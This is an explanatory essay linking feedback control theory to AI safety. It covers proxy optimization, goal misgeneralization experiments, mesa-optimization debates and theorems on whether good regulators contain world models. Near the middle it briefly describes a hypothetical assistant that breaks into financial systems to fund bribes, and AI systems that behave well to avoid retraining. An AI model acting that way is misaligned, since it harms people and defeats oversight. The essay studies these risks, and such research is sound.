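A controller with a set point stops raising the measured quantity once it reaches that value. Extremum-seeking control has no set point, and keeps adjusting its input in whichever direction raises the measured quantity. It is commonly used with solar panels, because the voltage at which a panel gives the most power changes with sunlight and temperature.

One version adds a small sine wave to the input. If v is the current setting, a is the size of the wave and J(v) is the measured quantity, the input is

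v + a sin ωt

where ω sets how fast the wave oscillates. For a small, slow wave, the measured quantity is approximately

J(v) + a J′(v) sin ωt

where J′(v) is the slope of J. The controller multiplies this measurement by sin ωt and averages the product. The average of sin ωt is zero and the average of its square is one half, so the result is a J′(v)/2, which is positive if a higher setting would raise J and negative if it would lower it. The controller changes v in proportion to this number and stops when the slope is zero. The circuit does make a kind of comparison between neighbouring settings, but it has to make it in the world, along the one path that the plant follows.

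This works well for the solar panel, since the controller measures power, which is what the owner wants. In an office, the measured quantity could easily be a poor proxy. Suppose the staff have a button to press when they feel cold, and they press it twice an hour when the room is at 20 degrees. As the room gets warmer they press it less and less, even after most of them are uncomfortably hot. An extremum-seeking controller that minimizes the number of presses will keep turning up the heating until it reaches its maximum, which brings the room to 30 degrees when it is 0 degrees outside.

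An integral controller could use the same button with a set point of two presses an hour. It would hold the room at 20 degrees and turn the heating down if the staff pressed the button less often. Neither controller searches a model, and both use the same proxy. They differ because this controller's objective has a stopping point, while the other's is open-ended. An open-ended objective brings back the concern that the proxy can keep improving after the thing people want has started to get worse.

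An extremum-seeking controller, which adjusts its output toward higher scores, can reach fewer of a proxy's errors than a program that ranks candidates. Suppose a device scores the room's temperature, and the score correctly peaks at 20 degrees, but a fault produces enormous scores between 27 and 28 degrees, with the highest at 27.5. A program that tried every heating level in small steps and kept the one with the best score would choose level 2.75, which heats the room to 27.5 degrees. An extremum-seeking controller that started near 20 degrees and varied the temperature by half a degree would stay near 20, because it would have to pass through lower scores to reach the fault.

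A disturbance can still take the controller to the false peak, such as a heat wave that warms the room to 27.5 degrees. When the weather then cools slowly, the controller turns up the heating to stay there, and it is heating at 2.75 by the time the outside temperature reaches 0. How many of a proxy's errors such a controller reaches therefore depends on how much disturbances move it, as well as on how long it runs.

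### Optimal in the model, fragile in the world

Engineers often choose a controller by optimizing its performance in a model. The controller doesn't rank options when it runs, but the optimization used to choose it can still leave it with a weakness. Optimization works well for the plant x′ = x + u. With a cost that penalizes squared error and squared effort, the best gain is always at least 2, and the loop is stable whenever the gain is above 1. The actuator could therefore lose almost half its strength, or become much stronger, without destabilizing the loop. Optimal controllers for linear plants with quadratic costs all have this safety margin if they can measure every variable that determines the plant's behaviour.

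Usually they cannot, and have to estimate some variables from noisy readings. The standard design, linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the state of the plant from a model and corrects the prediction with each new reading. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle proved that these controllers have no guaranteed margin at all. Doyle used a plant with two variables:

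x₁′ = x₁ + x₂

x₂′ = x₂ + u

The controller receives a noisy reading of x₁ only, and a random disturbance pushes both variables. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets how much error matters relative to effort. If σ is the intensity of the disturbance, the optimal design depends on two numbers, f = 2 + √(4 + q) for the control rule and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for the filter. Now let the actuator be m times as strong as the model assumes. From Doyle's equations, the loop can be stable only if

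1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10, and the loop is stable only if m lies between 0.92 and 1.01, so an actuator just over 1 percent too strong makes it unstable. If q and σ are both 9,996, then f and d are both 102, and the actuator can be at most about 0.01 percent too strong. This upper limit never exceeds 6.25 percent, even as q and σ approach zero. Putting more weight on error makes the margin smaller, even though it looks like asking for better control.

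The plant doesn't require such precision. The rule u = −4(x₁ + x₁′), which responds to x₁ and its rate of change, keeps the plant stable for any m above one half. This rule scores worse on the model's cost function because noise in a reading has an even larger effect on the reading's rate of change. The optimal controller avoids this problem by relying on its model, but the cost function doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Low cost in the model is thus a proxy for good performance in the world, and fully optimizing it can remove a stability margin that the real plant needs.

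*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) tested whether a system trained by trial and error, without the equations of the plant, avoids this problem. The test used a version of Doyle's plant that moves in discrete steps, with q and σ set to 1,000. The optimal controller for this version becomes unstable if the actuator is about 0.07 percent too strong or 2 percent too weak. The training program started from 30,000 random settings of a four-parameter controller, improved each in 100 small steps, and kept the best result. It computed the rewards exactly, which stands in for training on unlimited data.

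The winner's cost was 8.3 percent above the optimum. It could tolerate an actuator about 1.1 percent too strong or 3.7 percent too weak. Stopping short of the optimum had preserved a little more margin, but the winner was still nearly as fragile as the optimal controller. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that a controller like this might work in simulation and fail on the real machine, or work on one robot and fail on another from the same production line.

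The second example was a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. Controllers from 25 training runs scored between 0.0075 and 0.0085, where lower is better and the optimum is 0.0072. The most fragile controller tolerated a 1.3 percent change in the actuator's strength and the most robust tolerated 31 percent, on a measure that lets strength and timing vary together. Controllers with similar training scores can therefore differ greatly in how much change they withstand.

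On Doyle's plant, training with stronger random disturbances made the margins smaller. These disturbances push the plant from outside, so they don't reproduce an error in the actuator's strength, which changes the feedback loop itself. Venkataraman and Seiler therefore multiplied the controller's output during training by a random factor, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 in the strongest version. As they widened the range, the trained controllers tolerated larger actuator errors but performed worse in the original model.

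## Goal misgeneralization without internal search

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when every reading and every reward is correct, unlike the errors a controller makes when a stuck thermometer or a badly placed lamp gives it a false reading. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a failure in which an agent moved from its training conditions to new ones earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward.

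Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path. The goal-directed explanation is that the agent was trying to maximize some reward, and its probability calculation averages over many possible rewards. The alternative is that the agent followed a fixed rule without an aim, and its calculation averages over many possible rules. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and its path is more probable under the goal-directed explanation than under the alternative. In a small grid of squares, one agent walked reliably to where the goal used to be, and the goal-directed explanation was millions of times as probable as the alternative. Another agent got stuck when its starting square moved, and the calculated probability that it was goal-directed was only 7 percent.

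*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it succeed. It does not require the system to represent any goal internally. Both definitions exclude plain incompetence and describe a different problem from a wrong reward. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on a correct reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that neither paper formally defines how low the reward has to be.

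### Coins, keys and a misleading guide

CoinRun is a video game in which a character gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play it, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. The agents were feedforward neural networks, which turn each image of the game into an action in a single pass. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still dodged the enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end.

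Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agents that had only seen coins at the end of a level earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they were mostly hitting coins by accident.

To test whether the agents had learned to go right or to head for the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The training algorithm also produces a critic, which estimates future reward, and the critic rated positions just before the wall highest. An agent that searched for the positions its critic rated highest would have stopped there.

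In another of their games, an agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

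Shah and colleagues found a more damaging case in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. It earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated landscape, and during training a bot that knew the order often led the way. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck through incompetence and lost much less reward.

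An agent's own success can also change the conditions it faces. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent earned rewards for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly everything, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some trees standing.

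### The premises and a pair of thermometers

The argument behind these cases has three premises:

1. Training leaves several goals indistinguishable, or nearly so.
2. The system acquires one of them, which may not be the intended one.
3. The system's competence survives the move to conditions where the goals differ.

None of them mentions a system that compares candidates, though the argument also applies to such systems. Shah and colleagues imagine a program that learns from Alice's past bookings and then ranks flights for her. Alice likes cheap daytime flights, but above all she dislikes stops. Both times she booked, she took the only non-stop flight, which left at night and wasn't the cheapest. A program that assumes she likes high prices and night flights, and strongly dislikes stops, predicts both choices correctly. It then books her the worst flight on the next list.

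A heating controller can make the same kind of mistake without ranking anything. Suppose a boiler heats a room and the corridor outside it. At every step, each loses a tenth of its temperature difference with the outside and gains u degrees from the boiler. A learned controller with integral action receives a thermometer reading from both places and holds a weighted average of them at 20 degrees:

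w × room + (1 − w) × corridor

Training sets the weight w. If the two temperatures are always equal in training, every value of w produces the same heating and earns the same reward, so training does not push w toward the room's thermometer.

Then the corridor's outer door starts to let in a draught, and the corridor loses an eighth of the temperature difference per step instead of a tenth. With 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 10u and the corridor at 8u. The outcome now depends on w:

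| Weight on the room's thermometer | Heating | Room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 22.2 | 17.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.35 | 23.5 | 18.8 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 25 | 20 |

With a weight of 0, the controller controls the corridor's temperature well. If the outside temperature drops to −4, it raises the heating to 3, which keeps the corridor at 20 and brings the room to 26. Powers's test leads to the same conclusion. When a portable radiator adds half a degree per step to the room, the room warms from 25 to 30 degrees and the controller doesn't respond. When the same radiator is in the corridor, the controller cuts the heating to 2, and the room cools to 20. An engineer could correct this by changing one weight, so the controller also meets Shah and colleagues' condition that it be capable of the intended task.

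Training may even favour the corridor thermometer. Suppose both thermometers make random errors, and the room thermometer's errors have three times the variance because people keep walking past it. The weighted average of the two readings then has the smallest error when the room thermometer's weight is 0.25. A training program that rewards a steady 20 degrees would move the weight toward 0.25, and when the draught begins, the room would warm to 23.5 degrees. Langosco and colleagues similarly expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, or that give feedback more often.

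### When competence doesn't survive

The premise about competence is the most likely to fail for a controller. With the earlier gains of 0.4 on the current error and 0.05 on the running total, this controller would still settle if each unit of heating warmed the building by three degrees instead of one. At six degrees, it would overcorrect and the temperatures would keep swinging. That would be incompetence rather than goal misgeneralization, because the controller would hold neither the room nor the corridor steady.

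A feedback loop's stability margin therefore also limits how far from its training conditions the loop can pursue a wrong goal. The margin can be tiny, as it was for the optimal controller of Doyle's plant. But *Search in territory vs search in map* mentions that many controllers tolerate an inaccurate model, and these could keep pursuing a wrong goal under a wide range of conditions.

Some failures are hard to classify. If the corridor's radiator breaks, the corridor cools to 0 degrees, and the controller turns the heating up to maximum, which brings the room to 30. One could say the controller is failing to warm the corridor or succeeding in making the room as hot as possible. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can steer into arbitrarily bad states. That is plausible for an agent with many options.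 In this building, though, the occupants are better off when the controller succeeds in heating the corridor, which leaves the room at 25 degrees, than when it fails and the room reaches 30.

### Which goal a system acquires

More recent work has tried to predict an agent's goal from its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to find objects of various colours and shapes in mazes. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

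The agents tended to go by shape more than by colour. (In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained on a yellow line did the opposite, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.) The agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object changes the values of its features until the sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose the level is 4, all values start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. Training next on a red ring starts from a sum of 2, so "red" rises to 3 and "ring" to 1, while "cross" stays at 2. The agent would now prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, even though it was last trained on a ring. As with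 the thermometers, training determines the sum of the values but not how that sum is divided among the features.

In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, and all the agents used the same type of network in the same kind of maze.

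### Finding and preventing the wrong goal

An engineer who read the value of w could see the heating controller's problem before the draught began. Most trained networks are harder to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees that people can inspect. In one test, an agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal, and its tree showed that it had learned moves that suited only the training layout. The agent got stuck when the lava or the goal moved, so this was at least partly a failure of competence. Retraining with randomized layouts fixed the problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies language-model agents using probes, which decode information from a network's internal activity. The probes recover the agent's representation of the goal's location and the steps it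 plans to take.

More varied training can prevent goal misgeneralization, but only if it includes situations where the intended goal and the unintended one require different behavior. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how common these situations must be. In one of their mazes, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of the training mazes. The threshold was also about 10 percent in a version of keys and chests, and 1 percent in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

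Their explanation is that training can end with a policy that is only nearly optimal. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions in a fraction α of training situations. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. If training can end with any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may end with this one. In the heating example, if the draught occurs on one training evening in a thousand, the controller that follows the corridor has an average squared error of 25/1,000, or 0.025. An error of about 0.16 degrees every evening would give the same average.

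Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead train on the situations where a policy has the most regret, meaning it falls furthest short of the best possible policy. They prove that if training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy will be within ε of optimal in any mix of the situations considered. For the controller that follows the corridor, this method would keep choosing draughty evenings until w rose. In the experiments, such methods kept the mouse pursuing the cheese even when only 1 percent of the original mazes had the cheese away from the corner. One of them did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests because it estimated regret badly. The approach also requires a correct reward in the rare situations and some way to train in them.

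Other methods intervene after the conditions change. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there, went for the coin. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses planning agents that propose their own targets and can end up pursuing bad ones. It argues that a component that evaluates the targets can reject many of the bad ones. A plain controller doesn't compare candidate targets, so it lacks this safeguard.

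### What internal search would add

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper on mesa-optimizers, describes an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors, all of which are red in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might navigate to the red objects. One reader objected that a simple classifier without any search could make the same mistake, and asked what was new about it.

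Matthew Barnett, who invented the keys-and-chests game, made a similar objection in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* A small network could play the game by following walls until a key appeared, then moving toward it. Barnett proposed worrying instead about "malign generalization", in which a system does something so bad that its designers would have preferred it to fail completely. A follow-up, *malign generalization without internal search*, describes a lunar lander trained only on red landing pads. It adjusts its thrusters depending on whether red ground is to the left, to the right or directly below, so it could competently steer itself into a red crater.

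In a reply to Barnett's first post, Rohin Shah wrote that the main worry should be systems that behave as if they had the wrong goal, whether or not they run an explicit search. The experimental papers take the same position. Langosco and colleagues add that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization coincide only if one defines mesa-optimization very broadly. So goal misgeneralization doesn't require internal search, but search could still make it more likely or more harmful.

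Demski, who had questioned the exclusion of controllers in *Selection vs Control*, suggested with low confidence that a learned controller without search is more likely to behave incoherently outside its training conditions. A search program can apply one short objective to many situations, while a controller may have to learn a separate response for each. Demski allowed for exceptions, such as a controller that has a world model and an objective but calculates its actions directly.

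Brown and Young's results are some evidence against this suggestion. Their training did nothing to make an agent's choices consistent across new pairs of objects. Brown and Young used three quarters of an agent's results to give each object a single score, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were still right 89.7 percent of the time. The networks were small and feedforward, which leaves little room for search, but the researchers didn't look for search inside them or compare them with agents known to search. The new mazes were also much like the old ones, so they hardly tested whether the agents would stay competent.

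Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the mesa-optimization paper, replied to Barnett that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still seem to need optimization, though he was uncertain. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* gives a reason to expect controllers even so: search takes up computation and memory that a network could use for a better policy, so training may favour learned control.

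A different reason to single out search is that it can find new ways to reach a wrong goal. A commenter on Barnett's first post compared two prisoners. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans an escape, while Bob spends an hour a day planning one. If the prison has five independent barriers and each works 90 percent of the time, Carol's chance of getting out is one in 100,000. That calculation doesn't apply to Bob, who can look for a situation where all five fail at once.

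Two hypothetical cases in Shah and colleagues' paper differ in whether the behavior requires planning. In one, an assistant that learned to book restaurants for Alice's social life keeps booking them during a pandemic, which requires only a fixed habit. In the other, a programming assistant whose goal is to get people to accept its code eventually breaks into financial systems to get money for bribes. It never did this in training, so some process has to produce the plan.

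The early experiments offer little evidence of such inventiveness. The agent with the misleading guide kept following it, and the CoinRun agent kept going right even after it reached the wall. But new methods can also come from continued training, which is how the tree-chopping agent learned to leave some trees standing. Unlike a planner, though, such an agent has to try a method before training can reinforce it.

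## Whether good control requires a model of the world

A planner can find a new way to reach its goal by predicting the effects of possible actions. Power-seeking and deception depend on the same ability, because a system that gathers resources for later use, or behaves well now to avoid being retrained later, is acting on a prediction. A simple thermostat only reacts to errors that have already occurred. But if effective control always required a world model, meaning information from which one can predict the effects of the system's actions, any highly capable controller would have part of what it needs for foresight.

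In the heated room example, the formula that replaces the search program includes the rate of heat loss, but integral control does not need it. Several theorems describe when a controller must contain a model, but "model" means very different things across them.

### The good regulator theorem

The most famous argument that good control requires a model comes from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* says the paper has more than 1,700 citations, but that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

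Conant and Ashby consider a system that can be in various states, a regulator that sees the state and responds, and an outcome that depends on both the state and the response. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and k bits if there are 2ᵏ equally likely outcomes.

Suppose the outside temperature is 0, 5 or 10 degrees with equal probability, and the regulator reads it from an outdoor thermometer. The room settles at the outside temperature plus ten times the heating level, so levels of 2, 1.5 and 1 bring the room to 20 degrees in all three cases, and the entropy is zero. If the regulator chose at random between 1.5 and 2 whenever it was 5 degrees outside, the room would sometimes be at 25 and the entropy would be higher. The theorem establishes more generally that a regulator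 that achieves the lowest possible entropy and never randomizes needlessly always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call such a fixed rule a model of the system.

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues object that the rule could be a constant. If the weather made no difference to the room, the best regulator would use the same heating level every day, and by this definition it would still be a model of the weather. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out that the word "every" is also wrong, because the theorem leaves out regulators with needless randomness. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee good regulation. Heating levels of 1, 0.5 and 0 hold the room at 10 degrees in all three kinds of weather, which is just as predictable but much too cold.

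A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* argued that ordinary thermostats fall outside the theorem. The theorem's regulator receives the state of the system but not the outcome, whereas a thermostat measures the outcome and has no information about the weather. One can answer this by splitting the feedback loop into time steps, so that the temperature at the end of one step is the state the regulator receives at the next. The theorem then covers a proportional thermostat, but shows only that the thermostat responds to the same temperature in the same way.

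### Wentworth's repairs

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) strengthens the result in two stages. In the first, the regulator has incomplete information, such as a weather forecast that leaves the exact temperature uncertain. If the regulator maximizes expected utility without needless randomness, it takes the same action after any two observations that imply the same probabilities. For example, forecasts of "frost" and "two below zero" should lead to the same heating if both imply the same probability for each temperature.

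*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the counterpart for a regulator that minimizes entropy, and stresses that all these results are about behaviour. The regulator acts as if it calculated the probabilities, but a lookup table with the same responses would also satisfy the theorem.

In the second stage, Wentworth uses an information bottleneck to show that a regulator must construct a model internally. The regulator has to store a summary of its observations before it learns what its task is. A building's controller might read its instruments in the morning and learn only in the evening whether to keep a greenhouse above freezing or save electricity. If the possible tasks are varied enough, any two different sets of probabilities for the state of the world will call for different actions in at least one task. The smallest summary that keeps everything useful is then equivalent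 to the set of probabilities. A thermostat has the same task every day, so this argument gives no reason to expect a model inside it.

### Copying the source of a disturbance

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. If a controller completely cancels a class of disturbances, and continues to do so when the plant changes slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

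For a constant disturbance, the process is simply that each value equals the one before. Integral action contains the same rule, because the running total of the error stays the same whenever the error is zero. With 0 degrees outside, the total settles at 40. Multiplied by the gain of 0.05, this gives 2 degrees per step, which is what the room loses. A proportional controller keeps no such total, so it settles below 20 degrees.

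To cancel other kinds of disturbance, the controller needs other copies. If the outside temperature falls by a tenth of a degree per step, the heating has to keep rising. The integral controller can raise it steadily only if the error stays above zero, so the room settles at 19.8 degrees instead of 20. To remove this error, the controller needs a second integrator that adds up the first one's totals, because a steadily changing quantity is a running total of a constant. If the outside temperature instead swings between −5 and 5 degrees every 24 steps, the room swings by about a degree on either side of 20. To remove this swing, the controller needs an oscillator that keeps running with the same 24-step period even when the error is zero.

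The principle concerns controllers that stay exact despite changes such as a different rate of heat loss. The room's formula is not one of them, so it is not a counterexample. It holds the room at exactly 20 degrees in steady weather without a running total, but it uses a direct measurement of the outside temperature, and it missed its target once the draughty window had changed the heat loss.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes the classical principle as a result for linear plants and for disturbances that a finite linear system can generate. Engineers have extended it to many nonlinear plants under extra assumptions, but no equally complete version exists for nonlinear plants in general.

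The copy models the disturbance and need not include the plant. The running total continues the weather's pattern, which is a limited form of prediction, but it contains no figure for how fast the room cools or how strongly the heater warms it. So the model that the principle requires need not be the kind of world model that planning needs.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every regulator, though the models it describes may exist only in an observer's interpretation. They start with an agent, its environment and a "good set" of combined states in which the agent's task is going well. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

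A thermostat that can only turn the heater fully on or off is a simple example. After each step, it switches the heater on if the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. When the outside temperature is 0 degrees, a room at temperature T goes in one step to 0.9T + 3 with the heater on and 0.9T with it off. If the heater is on and the room is between 18 and 20 degrees, the next temperature is between 19.2 and 21. If the heater is off and the room is between 20 and 21, the next temperature is between 18 and 18.9. A room that starts in either condition therefore always stays between 18 and 21 degrees.

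An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 18 and 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 21. These beliefs update consistently. If the room was between 20 and 21 with the heater off, it must now be between 18 and 18.9, and the thermostat's new belief, 18 to 20, includes that range. The new belief is vaguer than it could be, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently in this way and always imply that its task is going well.

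The attributed beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open but has only one internal state, so an observer has to attribute the same belief to it whatever happens. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective who rules out suspects one by one would track real knowledge about the case. Virgo and colleagues conclude that, unlike Conant and Ashby, they have no reason to tell designers to start by building a model.

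The observer has to choose the agent's boundary, its task and the closed group of states, and the beliefs attributed to the agent depend on these choices. In the example, the observer also supplied the equation for the room. The thermostat's two states indicate roughly how warm the room is during normal operation, but not what would happen if the heater stayed on for an hour, which is the kind of information a planner would need.

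### How much a controller must observe

In a 2004 paper, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd related control to information about the current state. (Ashby's law of requisite variety, which limits control by the number of different responses available, is a related result.) Let X be the initial state of the environment, A the action and Y the state that results. With H for entropy, their theorem is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

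B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy can achieve, meaning one whose action doesn't depend on the state. I(X; A) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the action reveals about the state. Earplugs, for example, reduce noise blindly. Noise-cancelling headphones can reduce it further because they measure the incoming sound and play its inverse.

A guessing game shows how the theorem works. A computer picks a string of five random bits, and the player submits a five-bit string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. A player who sees none of the bits can do no better than to submit the same string every time, such as 11111, which makes 00000 twice as likely in the output as it was in the random pick. A player who sees the first few bits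 copies them and guesses 1 for the rest.

| Bits the player sees | Entropy of the output | Reduction from 5 bits | Information the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The guarantees are weak because the baseline, B, covers every way the computer might have picked its string, including ways that make the game easy. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a blind player who submitted 11111 would always get 00000, removing a full bit of entropy. B is therefore 1 bit, and a player has to remove more than that before the theorem implies anything.

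Comparing players only on the strings the computer picks would be more natural, but the inequality would not always hold. If wrong guesses scrambled the output, a blind player could end with more entropy than there was at the start. A well-informed player's advantage could then be larger than the information they had.

In some cases the baseline makes the theorem trivial. Suppose it rains half the time, and an agent has to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. The agent can also stay at home, which is always a failure. Staying at home makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so a blind policy already achieves the largest possible reduction in entropy. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent has any information about the weather, even if the agent checks it and is right 99 percent of the time.

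A version from August 2026 avoids this by measuring how far the results are from a goal instead of how predictable they are. When only success matters, the loss is −log₂ of the chance of success, averaged over situations. In the umbrella example, the best blind policy is to go out and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which has a loss of 1 bit. Always staying at home has an infinite loss. An agent's loss can be lower than the best blind policy's by at most the agent's mutual information with the weather plus a correction term. The correction is zero for an agent that never fails, so such an agent must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The baseline also uses the actual frequency of rain, so easier situations no longer weaken the guarantee.

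These theorems explain why good controllers usually need sensors, but information about the present state isn't a world model. A thermostat's heating level depends on the room's temperature, and that dependence is all the mutual information the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't require the thermostat to represent how the heater affects the room.

Ruffini aims for a broader conclusion by measuring regulation as compression. The complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a room that stays at 20 degrees has a much simpler temperature record than one that follows the weather. Ruffini compares the record with the regulator on and off, and shows that a large drop in complexity favours explanations in which the world and the regulator share a lot of structure. For any given pair of world and regulator, the upper limit on the pair's probability halves with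 each bit by which their shared information falls short of the drop. This does not rule out simple regulators. If a noisy machine has a mute button, a very short program that presses it can remove all the noise without containing any information about the noise.

### One goal or many

A policy can be excellent for a single goal without revealing much about the world. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a world with n states and m actions, where all possible rules for moving between states are equally likely beforehand. They prove that an optimal deterministic policy for any non-constant reward conveys exactly n log m bits about those rules. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, just enough to write down the policy as a list of 20 choices. A complete model of such a world contains 1,900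 independent probabilities.

Richens and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion by assuming an agent that is good at many goals. Their agent takes a goal as input, sees the current state of the world and picks an action. The world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. A goal can require several subgoals in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving every goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance for that goal.

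From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another given state. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P is 0.5 and the maximum goal depth is 51, the estimate of P is within 0.1 of the true value if the agent always achieves the best possible chance of success. If the agent is guaranteed only half that chance, the error can be up to 0.14. An agent that is competent at long enough goals must therefore encode an accurate model, even if it often fails.

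The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a boiler ignites on 70 percent of attempts. The agent's goal is for the boiler to ignite either at most r times in ten attempts or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. The chance of at most six ignitions is 35 percent, and the chance of at most seven is 62 percent. A competent agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 6 and "at most r" when r is 7. Someone who had never seen the boiler could infer from this switch that it ignites about 70 percent of the time, and goals with more attempts would give a more precise estimate.

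Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

A companion theorem covers myopic agents, which must reach their goal immediately after their first action. An agent can be optimal at all such goals even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90 and 60 percent or 20 and 10 percent. A myopic agent can still have a model. For example, the room's one-step formula is myopic but contains the rate of heat loss.

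The main theorem concerns new goals in a fixed world. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a similar result, that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half, though the estimates become less precise. At depth 101, for a transition with probability 0.5, the possible error for an agent that never falls short rises from 0.07 to 0.11. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomize, goals with only two alternatives are enough.

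The theorem also no longer requires the agent to see the true state of the world, so it holds even in a world where every state looks the same. The goals used in the proof make this possible. After the first action, the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually make the required attempts. Its knowledge shows only in the first action, when it chooses the more likely alternative. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has.

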